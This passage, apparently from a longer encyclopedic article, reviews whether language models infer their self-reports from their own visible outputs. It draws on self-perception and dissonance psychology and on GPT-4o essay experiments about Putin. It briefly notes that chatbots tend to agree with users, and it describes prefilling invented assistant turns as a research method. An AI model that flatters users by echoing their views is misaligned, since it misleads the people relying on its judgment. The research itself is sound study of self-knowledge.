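# Self-description by inference from a language model's own visible outputs

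## What does it mean for a model to learn about itself from its own outputs?

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce new text, one word or piece of a word at a time. Chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT run on language models. When a user asks a chatbot whether it likes risk, or whether it gives way when a user disagrees, it usually answers fluently. Such an answer is a self-report, a statement a model makes about its own abilities, states or dispositions (stable tendencies to behave in certain ways).

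One hypothesis is that a model answers questions about itself as an observer would, by reading text it has already produced, treating that text as evidence about whatever produced it, and reporting the conclusion. The idea comes from psychology, specifically Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, in which people's own behavior is the "primary data source" for their attitudes (*Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, 2026).

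Suppose a user offers a model ten choices in one conversation, each between a sure $50 and an even chance of $110 or nothing. The model gambles eight times and takes the sure money twice. The user then asks whether it likes risk, and it says yes. If the model is inferring this from its own outputs, it says yes because its eight gambles are in the conversation, and a stranger who read the same conversation would also say that the model likes risk.

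*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) points out that behavioral tests cover only a small fraction of the situations a deployed model may meet. Developers may therefore want to ask the model about itself instead, but if its answer only summarizes visible text, they could have read that text themselves.

### What a model can read

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers (billions of them in large models) that determine how it turns input text into output text. Ordinary use doesn't change the weights, so the ten gambles have no effect on them. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of examples, does change them.

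During a conversation, the model can draw on its context. *Context windows*, a documentation page from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes this as everything the model can consult while it writes a reply, counting the reply too, and compares it to working memory. On most of Anthropic's current models, it holds up to a million tokens (words or parts of words). The model receives the conversation as one long document, which special formatting divides into turns, including the user's turns and the assistant turns, which are formatted as the model's own speech.

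That formatting is only a label, and whoever sends the document controls it. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the company's interface for programmers is by default "stateless": it keeps nothing between requests, so the programmer's software sends the full conversation again each time. Earlier assistant turns don't have to come from Claude at all. A researcher can write eight gambles into the assistant turns of a model that never made them, then ask it about risk. Text that someone else has placed in an assistant turn is a prefill. (Anthropic keeps the word for text at the very end of a conversation, which the model must then continue. Its interface rejects that for models newer than Claude 4.5 but still accepts invented earlier turns.)

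Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, point out that any model could receive another model's conversation history and continue as though it had been there from the start. They suggest thinking of the model as a new instance at every turn, with the history as its input. On this view, a model receives even its own earlier answers as text, just as it would another model's.

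When a user starts a new conversation, the model's context contains none of its earlier outputs. The ten gambles are gone unless software stored them and shows them to the model again. So a model's memory of its past behavior consists of its visible outputs, the text it has produced that it or anyone else can read. There are four main kinds of visible output.

- Earlier answers in the same conversation, like the ten choices.
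- Written reasoning. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a line such as "the gamble pays more on average, so I'll take it" is better evidence about a disposition than the bare choice.
- Replayed transcripts. Anthropic lets paying users ask Claude to search their past chats and bring the relevant parts into the current one.
- Memory files. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a directory of notes that Claude writes, that the developer's application stores, and that Claude reads back in later conversations. A note can record what happened ("gambled 8 times in 10") or a conclusion somebody has already drawn ("likes risk"), and a later conversation may have no way to check the second against the first.

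A behavioral record is a set of such outputs, or measurements of behavior, that an experimenter collects and gives to a reader as evidence. The natural control is an outside reader, either a different model or a person, who gets the same record and the same question.

Giving a model and an outside reader the same record takes some care when the record includes written reasoning. Recent Claude models keep their earlier reasoning in context by default, while on older ones the interface strips it out. Only some models can read each other's reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* gives the example of Claude Opus 5.5, which cannot read the reasoning Claude Fable 5.1 wrote; the interface drops those passages without raising an error. An outside reader in that position would have less to work from, and might do worse for that reason alone.

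### Four sources of a self-report

A model that answers "yes, I like risk" could have inferred this from its own earlier outputs. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives another example, in which a model may notice that a user has jailbroken it, meaning tricked it out of its safety training, because it sees unusual responses in its earlier turns. Lindsey calls this useful in practice but excludes it from his definition of introspective awareness, which requires that an internal state influence the report without going through the model's own output. Other researchers would count some inference of this kind as introspection.

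A model could also base its self-description on general knowledge of how AI assistants behave. The text that models train on contains a great deal about chatbots, and a model could describe itself as careful and balanced because assistants usually are. Such a description would fit AI assistants in general as well as it fits the model giving it. In one of Blandfort and Pawar's examples, Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, estimated that it would abandon a correct answer under pushback 0% of the time, and it gave the same estimate for "a capable AI assistant". Blandfort and Pawar suspect that nothing in ordinary training rewards a model for keeping track of its own particular tendencies, while the training text contains plenty of information about assistants in general.

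Training might nonetheless store knowledge about a particular model in that model's weights. If engineers fine-tune a model on thousands of examples of choosing to gamble, the model gambles more, and it may also become able to report this tendency when its context contains no gambles.

Lastly, the report might draw directly on the model's current internal states. These are its activations, patterns of numbers that it computes while processing text and that change with the input. Researchers test for this dependence by changing the activations while leaving the text alone. In Lindsey's method, concept injection, they add a pattern that represents a concept and then ask the model whether it notices anything. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), the model has to answer before it has written any text from which it could infer the change.

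Access to its current states might not help a model much with a question like "do you like risk?". A disposition is a rate across many situations, and Blandfort and Pawar argue that such a rate exists only as a policy spread through the weights, which no single run of the model represents. The model would also need to read the right states. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) pushed the activations of four open models in various directions and measured the effects on their questionnaire answers and their choices in two games of risk, one with cards and one with balloons. Directions derived from descriptions of risk-loving or outgoing people clearly changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests, but the game choices in none of 40. Directions derived from a model's own game choices changed those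 choices in all 16 tests, but changed the questionnaire answers only weakly. Access to the states that drive its answers about risk might therefore not give a model access to those that drive its choices.

Stored knowledge and access to current states are the two candidates for privileged access, a way of knowing about oneself that an outside reader with the same evidence lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) uses the stock example of hunger, which a person knows she feels without consulting any evidence, while everyone else has to go by her face or her words. Its strict version for language models requires that an observer who knows only the model's input and output texts cannot reliably recover the quantity in question, and that the model can, because its internal states encode it. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman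 and colleagues, 2025) adds that the model's route must be more reliable than any route a third party could take using the same amount of computation or less, since a third party who can get the answer as reliably with no more computation doesn't need the model's report.

The four sources predict different things, and most of the experiments on self-knowledge exploit the differences.

| Source of the self-report | The model answers in a fresh context | An outside reader gets the same record | Fine-tuning changes the disposition |
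|---|---|---|---|
| Its behavioral record | Report falls back to a generic answer | Does about as well | Report follows the old record while that stays in context |
| General knowledge of AI assistants | Report stays the same | Gives the same answer even without the record | Report stays the same |
| Knowledge in the weights | Report survives | Does worse, at least on a short record | Report moves, perhaps late |
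| Current internal states | Report survives | Does worse unless the text gives the state away | Report moves if the states do |

No single column is conclusive. A report that persists in a fresh context could still be generic, which an experimenter can check with an outside reader or a round of fine-tuning. To tell stored knowledge from current states, the experimenter has to alter the activations while holding the text and weights fixed, because only a report that depends on current states should then change.

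Each test can also give misleading results. Kocielnik and colleagues cite earlier work in which models' stated intentions agreed with their behavior only within a single session, which is roughly what record-reading predicts. But they note that in a shared session, the model's behavior may instead follow from the answer it has just given. Outside readers need to see the whole input, because the question itself can contain clues. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, show that simple classifiers with access only to the input can match models on some tasks that researchers had taken as evidence of inner access. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on records of their own behavior, the models got better at some narrow self-predictions, but their behavior also changed, so a tuned model was partly describing how it behaved before tuning.

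### The ten gambles as a calculation

An ideal reader of the record would use Bayes' rule, which says how far evidence should move a belief. Imagine only two kinds of agent. Risk-takers choose the gamble 80% of the time and cautious agents 30%. Before seeing any choices, the reader thinks there is one risk-taker for every fifty cautious agents, which seems a reasonable guess about AI assistants, though the number is only for illustration. The rule is then:

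posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the record would be if a risk-taker had produced it. Every gamble multiplies it by 0.8/0.3, about 2.67. Every sure thing multiplies it by 0.2/0.7, about 0.29. Eight gambles and two sure things give

(0.8/0.3)⁸ × (0.2/0.7)² ≈ 209

and odds of 209 to 50, or a probability of about 81% that the model is a risk-taker. Shorter records do much less.

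| Record | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a risk-taker |
|---|---|---|
| No choices | 1 | 2% |
| 2 gambles in 2 | 7.1 | 12% |
| 4 gambles in 4 | 51 | 50% |
| 8 gambles in 10 | 209 | 81% |

After seeing the model gamble on both of two offers, the reader should still say that the model is probably cautious, just as it would have with no record at all. So a generic self-description doesn't prove that a model ignored its record. The model may have weighed the record correctly and found too little evidence to overturn a strong expectation about assistants. Only a more graded question could distinguish these cases, such as how likely the model is to gamble on the next offer. The reader's answer to that should have risen from 31% to 36%.

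Something like this calculation describes part of what real models do, though they are not ideal readers. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, filled the context of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, with up to 128 questions and answers in the voice of a persona such as a narcissist, and measured how likely the model was to answer the next question in the same voice. They fitted the rule in its logarithmic form, where the log of the posterior odds is the log of the prior odds plus the log of the likelihood ratio, with an added term for direct changes to the activations. The fitted rule's predictions on held-out data correlated with the model's probabilities at 0.98.

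However, each further example added less evidence than the one before. If the ten gambles carried only half their weight on the log scale, the 81% would drop to about 22%. Bigelow and colleagues also measured the model's next answer in a persona, which differs from a considered statement about its own tendencies, since a record can change what a model does as well as what it would say about itself.

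That second point also weakens the record as evidence. The calculation treats the ten choices as independent, but the model could see the first nine when it made the tenth, and may have gambled partly because it had gambled before. The strength of the evidence also depends on the circumstances. If the user had told the model to take every gamble, risk-takers and cautious agents would both have obeyed, so the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the choices would be no evidence of the model's attitude to risk.

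The rule has no term for who is reading the record. An outside reader with the same prior odds, the same 80% and 30%, and the same ten choices also gets 81%. To do better, the model would need other information, such as stored knowledge, which would enter as a different prior. Suppose the model is a risk-taker and training has led it to put even odds on being one. After two gambles in two choices, it would be 88% sure, against the outside reader's 12%. After all ten choices, it would be above 99%, against 81%. If the record doubled to sixteen gambles in twenty choices, the outside reader would be above 99% too. Anyone can learn a stable disposition from enough transcripts, so an experimenter looking for privileged access to one should test where the record is short or missing.

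## What did psychologists find when they proposed this about people?

Daryl Bem, an American social psychologist, set out self-perception theory in a 1967 paper and restated it more generally in a 1972 review. He held that people come to know their attitudes and emotions partly by observing their own behavior and its circumstances. When internal cues are weak or ambiguous, he argued, a person is in much the same position as an outside observer, who has only the behavior and its circumstances to go on. One of his examples is a man who says he supposes he likes brown bread, since he is always eating it. His wife could say the same of him from the same evidence.

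How much an act reveals depends on its circumstances. In an early experiment, Bem taught people to answer questions about themselves truthfully when a light of one color was on and to lie when a light of another color was on. He then had them declare cartoons funny or unfunny with one of the two lights on. Their later opinions agreed more closely with what they had said under the truth light than under the lie light.

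The condition about weak internal cues has some direct support. In 1981 Shelly Chaiken and Mark Baldwin gave people a questionnaire worded to bring to mind either their green habits or their wasteful ones, then asked how environmentally minded they were. The habits people had just recalled shaped the answers of those with poorly formed views of themselves as environmentalists, but had little effect on those with well-formed views.

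### One dollar or twenty

Bem offered his theory as a rival to cognitive dissonance theory, which Leon Festinger published in 1957. Festinger held that a person aware of two conflicting thoughts feels an unpleasant tension and tries to relieve it, for instance by changing an opinion. Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, tested this on 71 male students at Stanford. Each spent half an hour filling and emptying a tray of spools with one hand, and another half hour giving 48 pegs quarter turns. The experimenter then told some of them that an assistant had failed to turn up. He offered them either one dollar or twenty to tell the next participant, who was secretly working for him, that the tasks had been fun. Later, an interviewer who did not know about the payment asked every student how enjoyable the tasks had been, on a scale from −5 to +5.

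Festinger and Carlsmith treated the amount of tension as a function of D/(D + C), where D is the sum of the thoughts that conflict with the statement and C is the sum of those that fit it. A payment adds to C, so twenty dollars should produce less tension than one dollar, and less change of opinion. As predicted, the students paid one dollar liked the tasks best.

Bem thought the ratings could be explained without the tension. A man who hears himself praise a task for twenty dollars can attribute the praise to the money, while a man who does it for one dollar may conclude that he must have liked the task. To test whether this reasoning could produce the ratings, Bem ran what he called an interpersonal simulation. He played 75 students a tape about a student named Bob Downing, who had done the same two tasks. One group heard only this description. The others also heard that Bob had accepted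 either one dollar or twenty to recommend the tasks, and then listened to the same recording of him doing so. Everyone estimated how Bob would rate the tasks.

| Condition | Festinger and Carlsmith's participants, rating themselves | Bem's observers, estimating Bob's rating |
|---|---|---|
| No statement, no payment | −0.45 | −1.56 |
| One dollar | +1.35 | +0.52 |
| Twenty dollars | −0.05 | −1.96 |

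The observers guessed too low in every condition, by 0.8 to 1.9 points, but they also guessed much higher for the one-dollar student than for the others. Since they had no tension to relieve, inference from behavior is enough to produce the pattern, although this doesn't show that the original participants relied on inference.

If the students did infer their enjoyment from their own praise, they reasoned badly. Counting those they later dropped, Festinger and Carlsmith offered a dollar to 27 students. One refused, two told the woman the truth, and the other 24 praised the dull task more or less as asked. Since nearly everybody praised it, bored or not, the praise was almost worthless as evidence of enjoyment, even at one dollar. In the terms of the ten gambles, its likelihood ratio was barely above 1. To infer enjoyment from it, both the students and Bem's observers would have had to underestimate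 how hard it is to refuse a flustered experimenter.

### What the observers did not know

Russell Jones, Darwyn Linder and colleagues objected in 1968 that Bem's observers knew nothing of Bob's attitude before he spoke, whereas a participant who had just spent an hour turning pegs presumably knew that it bored him. When Jones and colleagues told observers more about the person's starting attitude, the simulation stopped reproducing the participants' results.

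Bem replied that the extra information made the simulation less faithful, because a participant's earlier attitude is no longer vivid to him once he has acted. In 1970 he and Keith McConnell tested this with 48 students, some of whom wrote essays against a view they had stated earlier. Asked to recall that view, the students tended to report one that matched their new opinion, and did not notice that they had changed. This supports Bem's reply, but dissonance theory can also explain it, since forgetting an old opinion is another way to remove a conflict. Similar experiments meant to decide between the two theories followed in the early 1970s, and each side could usually explain the other's results. By 1975 someone had published an argument that no such experiment could settle the question.

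*Attitude change and attitude attribution* (1973) improved on Bem's method by having observers watch real people instead of hearing about them. Each observer saw one participant do the dull task and then praise it insincerely, and estimated how much that participant had enjoyed it. The estimates tracked the participants' own ratings "to a remarkable extent". But the observers attributed the least enjoyment to people who had freely chosen to give the praise, which is the opposite of what Bem's theory implies. Wegner and Finstuen (1977) found that observers who concentrated on the person based their judgments on how much that person seemed to want to act, while observers who concentrated on the situation looked to the outside incentives. An experimenter can therefore change how well observers match participants by changing what the observers attend to.

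### A tension that only the participant could feel

In *Dissonance and the pill* (1974), Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper looked for the tension itself. They gave 77 male college freshmen a pill, supposedly for a separate study, and told each one that it would make him tense, make him relaxed, or have no side effects. According to Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel's teaching guide to the experiment, the students then wrote an essay against their own opinion, supporting a ban on inflammatory speakers. Some students felt free to refuse, and others did not.

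Among students who expected no side effects from the pill, those who freely chose to write the essay changed their opinions more than those who were compelled to, which is the usual result. The difference nearly disappeared among students who expected the pill to make them tense, and grew among those who expected it to relax them. Self-perception theory doesn't explain this, because the essay and the freedom to refuse were the same whatever the pill's supposed effect. Dissonance theory does. Students who blame the pill for their tension have no need to change their minds, while students who feel tense despite a supposedly relaxing pill would infer that they are especially tense, and so have more reason to change their opinions.

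That feeling gave the students evidence that no observer had, but they still had to infer what it meant, relying on what someone had told them about a pill. They were often wrong. So the experiment counts against the claim that people have only their behavior to go on, but not against the broader claim that they interpret themselves.

Zanna, Cooper and Russell Fazio proposed in *Dissonance and self-perception* (1977) that self-perception theory applies when people endorse a position within their latitude of acceptance, the set of positions they find acceptable, and that dissonance theory applies when they endorse one outside it. Someone who wants a small tax cut might tolerate a larger one and reject a tax rise. Arguing for the larger cut doesn't conflict with his views, so if he moves toward it afterwards, he has probably inferred that he favors it. Arguing for the rise produces tension.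 To test this, they gave some participants something outside themselves to blame any tension on. Of these participants, those who endorsed a position they rejected showed no change of opinion relative to people who had little choice, while those who endorsed an acceptable position still changed.

Other psychologists disputed the proposal, and its defenders answered in *On the relationship of data to theory* (1979) that neither theory alone accounts for all the results. That position remains the most useful compromise, but it rests on little data. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) lists ten participants per condition for the pill experiment and eight for the 1977 experiment.

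### The large replication

A much bigger experiment has since cast doubt on the effect that both theories set out to explain. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, recruited 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. In most laboratories, students wrote in favor of raising tuition fees, either after being reminded that they could decline (high choice) or after simply being told to write (low choice). A third group wrote on a neutral topic. Average support for the policy was about the same with high choice (2.60) and low choice (2.66), and lower after the neutral essay (2.14).

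Writing the essay changed opinions slightly, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and freedom to refuse made no difference. This fits poorly with Bem's theory as well as Festinger's. For Bem, an essay written under orders should be weak evidence of the writer's attitude, just as a reader learns nothing about a model from a gamble the user demanded. Festinger and Carlsmith had already discussed a simpler explanation in 1959, that people who have to make a case think up arguments and persuade themselves, which doesn't require them to conclude anything about their own character.

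Critics argued that the low-choice students had not felt compelled, since on average they rated their own freedom near the middle of the scale. Sleegers and colleagues concede that this may have mattered, but they point to nine earlier studies in which researchers reported support for dissonance theory even though low-choice participants felt even freer than these students.

Vaidis and colleagues also criticize the practice of dropping participants who refuse or defy the instructions, because those people probably hold the strongest opinions and would have changed them least. The same criticism applies to the 1959 experiment, where both students who told the woman the truth were in the one-dollar group. Leaving them out probably raised that group's average.

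### Explaining one's own choices

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, extended the argument from attitudes to reasons. They reviewed evidence that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their responses, and argued that people explain what influenced them using theories about what would plausibly influence anyone. In their best-known study, shoppers picked the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but 40% of shoppers chose the rightmost and 12% the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked.

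Another study, by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, is more useful for testing models because it included observers. Students read a job applicant's file, judged her on several traits, and said how much various details had swayed them, such as her looks or her having spilled coffee. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how much such details would sway a reader. Their guesses closely matched the readers' reports, but for most traits neither matched the effects the study measured. For intelligence, both were accurate. So people are sometimes right about what influenced them, but an observer may be right too.

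Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that an effect such as position shows up only across many shoppers, so no single shopper could have noticed it. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that skeptics who rely on the stocking study are wrong about what introspection is supposed to be about. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that people know things about themselves that observers don't, including their current sensations and what they are paying attention to. Their evidence bears mainly on whether people know what caused a response, and much less on whether they know what they think or feel now.

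In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. On three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap immediately on about 13% of these trials, and on no more than about a quarter even when later suspicions were counted generously. On the rest, they explained a choice they had not made, and some cited features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. Johansson and Hall named this choice blindness. They later found that people who had accepted a swapped photograph became more likely to pick that face when they saw the pair again. As Bem would have predicted, a false record of people's behavior can change their preferences, at least when those preferences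 are as slight as these.

### Is all self-knowledge interpretation?

The philosopher Peter Carruthers takes the most sweeping view. In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), he argues that people know their own thoughts through the same faculty they use to read other minds. That faculty receives only sensory input. When people apply it to themselves, the input includes inner speech, mental images and bodily feelings as well as visible behavior, but never a judgment or a decision directly. On this account, people usually know themselves better than strangers know them because they have more to interpret and have been collecting it for longer. Carruthers relies on cases where people confidently misreport themselves, especially the essay experiments, in which they seem to get a current attitude wrong and not just its cause.

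The main reply is that such cases show only that people sometimes interpret themselves. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich distinguish explaining one's mental states from detecting them, and propose that detection uses a simple internal mechanism that takes a belief and produces the further belief that one holds it. Someone could have such a mechanism and still invent reasons when a psychologist asks for them. Carruthers answers that invented reports feel no different from accurate ones to the person making them, and that nobody has drawn a principled line between the two. The errors can't show that interpretation is the only way people know their own mental states, and the large replication makes the essay experiments weaker support for Carruthers than they were in 2011. But if his view is right, a person who describes their own mental states more accurately than an observer does may simply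 have had more evidence to interpret in the ordinary way.

### What an experiment on a model can borrow

Bem had to summarize a situation for his observers and hope that he had left out nothing important. An experimenter working with language models can give an outside reader every word that the first model read, including any statement of its earlier attitude, which answers much of the objection from Jones and colleagues. Agreement between the model and the outside reader is still ambiguous, however. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objects that the match between participants and observers, which Nisbett and Wilson relied on, is a confounded test, and two parties can indeed reach the same answer by different routes. Cases where the record is wrong are more informative. As the counterpart of swapping the photograph, a researcher can prefill a choice that the model never made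 and see whether its self-report follows that choice.

Perceived choice is easy to vary in a prompt, and researchers have given OpenAI's GPT-4o the essay task with and without the freedom to refuse. The experimenter needs to check that the model registered the difference, as the dispute over the midpoint rating shows. The experiment should also include a neutral essay, because otherwise a model that was only persuaded by its own arguments will look like one that has drawn a conclusion about itself.

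Evidence that only the actor has is the hardest to arrange, but Cooper, Zanna and Peter Taves produced it in 1978 by giving students real drugs instead of a story about a pill. Students who had unknowingly taken a mild sedative changed their opinions little after writing the essay, and those who had unknowingly taken a mild stimulant changed them more. An observer could not have known which capsule a student had swallowed, and so could not have predicted the difference from the student's behavior and instructions. Researchers do the equivalent to a model when they alter its activations without changing its text.

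## Do a model's stated attitudes follow what it has just written?

In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) gave the essay task to GPT-4o through the ChatGPT website in autumn 2024. They had it write essays for or against Vladimir Putin and then asked for its own opinion of him.

The researchers began each conversation by asking GPT-4o for an essay of about 600 words, supposedly as material for a future study. They told it that it could "freely choose" whether to present Putin as a good or a bad leader, but added that they already had a few essays of one kind and needed more of the other. Experiments on people use the same method because participants then write what the experimenter wants while feeling that they had a choice. In the control conversations, the essay was about the normal distribution (the bell curve).

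The researchers then announced an unrelated task. They told GPT-4o not to base its answers on the essay and to give its "true perceptions" of Putin from its broad knowledge of the world. It rated him from 1 to 7 on his overall leadership, his effect on Russia, his economic policies and his vision. Each question went into a separate branch of the conversation, so the model could read its essay but not its other ratings. They also switched off ChatGPT's memory feature, which could have carried information from one conversation to the next.

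In the first study, which had 150 conversations, GPT-4o's ratings of Putin followed the essays it had just written. The researchers combined the four ratings into one score, where 0 is the average across all conversations and 1 is one standard deviation above it. GPT-4o scored Putin at +1.04 after praising him, −1.03 after condemning him, and almost exactly 0 after writing about the normal distribution. The two kinds of Putin essay gave a Cohen's d of about 3.8, which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within each group. Psychologists usually call 0.8 a large effect.

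The comparison with people is misleading, though, because repeated answers from one model vary much less than answers from different people, and a small spread inflates d. In one pilot study, d reached 18.8 when the average ratings were 4.9 and 2.0. The raw ratings are easier to interpret. In another pilot, GPT-4o put Putin's overall leadership at 5.1 ("slightly good") after praising him, 2.1 ("somewhat bad") after condemning him, and 4.0 after the neutral essay. That is still a large shift for a model that had just read an instruction to consult its general knowledge, at least in the main studies. (The pilot's instructions were milder.)

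### Does it matter whether the model "chose" its essay?

The second study used 900 conversations, 150 in each of six conditions. In half of them, the researchers again offered the model a free choice. In the other half, they demanded a particular essay, with sentences such as "I insist you write a positive essay about Putin."

| Essay | Score after an order | Score after an apparent choice |
|---|---|---|
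| For Putin | +0.85 | +1.24 |
| Normal distribution | −0.10 | +0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |
| Gap between for and against | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| The same gap as Cohen's d | 3.2 | 4.2 |

Apparent choice widened the gap between GPT-4o's stated attitudes toward Putin after praising him and after condemning him by about a third. Relative to the control conversations, it added about 0.29 to the effect of praising him and 0.27 to the effect of condemning him. To check whether GPT-4o had written better essays when it could choose, and then found them more persuasive, the researchers had Claude 3.5 rate all 600 Putin essays on qualities such as clarity and positivity. Controlling for these ratings reduced the extra gap only from 0.56 to 0.53.

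Bem's theory predicts this difference, because an essay written on instruction reveals less about its writer than one written by choice. Dissonance theory also predicts it, for a different reason, so the experiment can't distinguish the two theories, even though the journal version of the study replaced "cognitive consistency" in the preprint's title with "cognitive dissonance". If anything, GPT-4o's neutral starting point on Putin's leadership fits Bem's theory better, since neither essay contradicted a firm opinion.

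Lehr and colleagues argue that because all the main theories of these effects assume a self whose choices matter, GPT-4o must have developed "some functional analog to the human sense of self". They don't mean that it is conscious or has free will, and they think the most likely explanation is that the model mimics human patterns it absorbed from text.

The data don't fully support this conclusion. Bem's observers, who were judging someone else, guessed that Bob enjoyed the dull task more when he had praised it for one dollar than for twenty. Any reader who understands that orders and payments make an act less revealing can take them into account, even if someone else performed the act. GPT-4o could have treated the conversation as a document about some writer and given less weight to the essays written under orders. Giving the same conversations to a different model and having it estimate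 what their author thought of Putin could settle this.

The essay was also poor evidence of GPT-4o's attitude even when GPT-4o had apparently chosen which side to argue. When Claude 3.5 estimated from the "free choice" essays how good a leader their author thought Putin was, its estimates averaged 6.55 for the essays in favor and 1.19 for those against. So GPT-4o almost always wrote what the researchers said they needed, and in the terms of the ten gambles, the likelihood ratio was close to 1. The same weights produced both sets of "true perceptions", so the two sets can't both be accurate reports of a stable attitude. If GPT-4o did infer its opinion from its essay, it made the same mistake as the students who praised the pegs.

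### Priming by nearby text

A simpler explanation is that the essay primed the ratings, because a favorable rating is a more natural continuation after 600 words about Putin's achievements. Self-perception involves an extra step, in which the model uses the essay to infer what its author thinks and then answers as that author.

Most of the effect looks like priming. The gap between the two essays was 1.76 even when GPT-4o had been ordered to write them, about three quarters of the gap under apparent choice. If GPT-4o had been inferring its attitude from the essays and fully discounting the ordered ones, there would have been no gap under orders. People also discount orders imperfectly, so some of the 1.76 could still come from self-perception, but the result can be explained without it.

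Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, tested the idea by changing who wrote the essay. They repeated the first Putin study three times. In some conversations the model wrote the essay, and in others the user's message supplied it. The first repeat used the chat website, the second used the API, and the third put the whole exchange in a single block of text, tagged as the work of either the model or the user. The ratings followed the essay's slant in every case, so an essay can move a model's ratings even when the model neither wrote it nor was presented as its author.

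Lehr and colleagues treated a "context window effect" as a rival hypothesis that they could reject if choice mattered. Cummins and colleagues reply that this mixes levels of explanation, because everything a model does in a conversation depends on its context, including any effect of the word "choose". Models also respond to arbitrary details of wording and formatting, and Cummins and colleagues see no evidence that the effect of choice is of a different kind.

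They are right that priming is enough to produce the basic shift. Their claim that a model cannot meaningfully distinguish its own text from the user's is less convincing, since the formatting of a conversation labels each turn, and whether a model uses those labels is a question for experiments. A shift after both kinds of essay also doesn't prove that both have the same cause. A model might rate Putin highly after a user's favorable essay because it tends to agree with users, and after its own because it treats the essay as its opinion. More importantly, they repeated only the first study, in which every essay came with an apparent choice, so their experiments don't test whether an apparent choice affects the model differently from an order.

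In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) deny that they anthropomorphized the model, pointing out that they had described mimicry and disclaimed sentience. They also present new data that they say invalidate the critics' evidence. Their original choice result already counts against the simplest version of the priming account, in which slanted words in the context are all that matter. The orders and the offers of a choice both began by mentioning good and bad portrayals of Putin. The orders then named only the side that the researchers wanted ("pro-Putin", "good leader", "positive"), while the offers kept mentioning both. If the simple priming account were right, the orders should have moved the ratings at least as much as the offers did.

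The table sets out what each explanation predicts in its pure form.

| What the experimenter changes | Priming by nearby text | Self-perception |
|---|---|---|
| The user supplies the essay | Ratings shift as much | Ratings shift less, or not at all |
| The user orders the essay | Ratings shift as much | Ratings shift less |
| The model picks a side, but writes no essay | Ratings barely shift | Ratings shift, since the pick is itself evidence |

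The evidence on the first row favors priming, though an adequate test would compare the sizes of the two shifts. The evidence on the second row favors self-perception as the explanation for about a quarter of the gap. The third row would be the cleanest test, because a bare choice contains hardly any slanted text, but neither the original study nor the critique tried it.

### What else could explain the choice effect?

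The orders differed from the offers in wording as well as in the freedom they gave. "I insist" is an odd thing to say to a chatbot, and may have made GPT-4o more guarded for the rest of the conversation. One of the team's pilot studies had two no-choice conditions. In one, the researchers ordered a particular essay, and in the other they said they had assigned it at random. A careful reader should infer nothing about the writer from either essay. The gap in stated attitudes between the essays for and against Putin was 1.25 after an order, 1.64 after a random assignment, and 2.15 after an apparent choice. With about twenty conversations in each condition, the difference between 1.25 and 1.64 could be chance, but if it is real, wording accounts for some of the choice effect.

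GPT-4o may also have taken a demand for an essay praising Putin as a sign that the user admired him, and chatbots tend to agree with their users. Lehr and colleagues suspected that this inflated the shift mainly after orders, hiding part of the choice effect, so they told the model to disregard the essay and give its true perceptions. The extra gap under choice was 0.26 in a small pilot without this instruction and 0.87 in another with it, which fits their suspicion.

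A third possibility is that GPT-4o learned the result from psychology textbooks. The essay experiment is among the best known in the field, and the prompts stayed close to its usual wording. In the large replication across 39 laboratories, however, the freedom to refuse made no difference, so GPT-4o's behavior matched the textbook account better than the replication. This doesn't prove that it was imitating a published finding, and the researchers didn't test that by disguising the experiment.

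It's also unclear whether GPT-4o registered the choice at all. In the Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are* (2025), Mahzarin Banaji, a senior member of the team, says that GPT-4o shifted more when it "believed" that it had chosen which essay to write. In five of the pilots, the researchers asked GPT-4o after the essay to agree that it had, or had not, chosen freely, and four of these showed a choice effect despite small samples. But when they moved the experiment from the website to the API, GPT-4o often answered, reasonably, that it had had no choice, even in the choice condition. In separate branches of the same conversations, where the researchers didn't ask, its ratings still shifted more after an apparent choice. So the effect can appear where the model would often deny having chosen if asked, which counts against the view that it inferred its attitude from its own free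 choice.

### What would a self-perceiving model do, step by step?

Researchers at Google DeepMind and two universities have built an agent whose instructions, based on Bem's theory, have it infer its attitudes from its behavior. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* describes simulated people taking part in classic psychology experiments. Each has a name, a personality and invented childhood memories, and Gemma 2, a small open model, generates their words and actions. Another program narrates the world around them. Every two simulated minutes, the agent based on Bem's theory goes through the same sequence of steps.

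1. It summarizes the character's situation from the character's memories.
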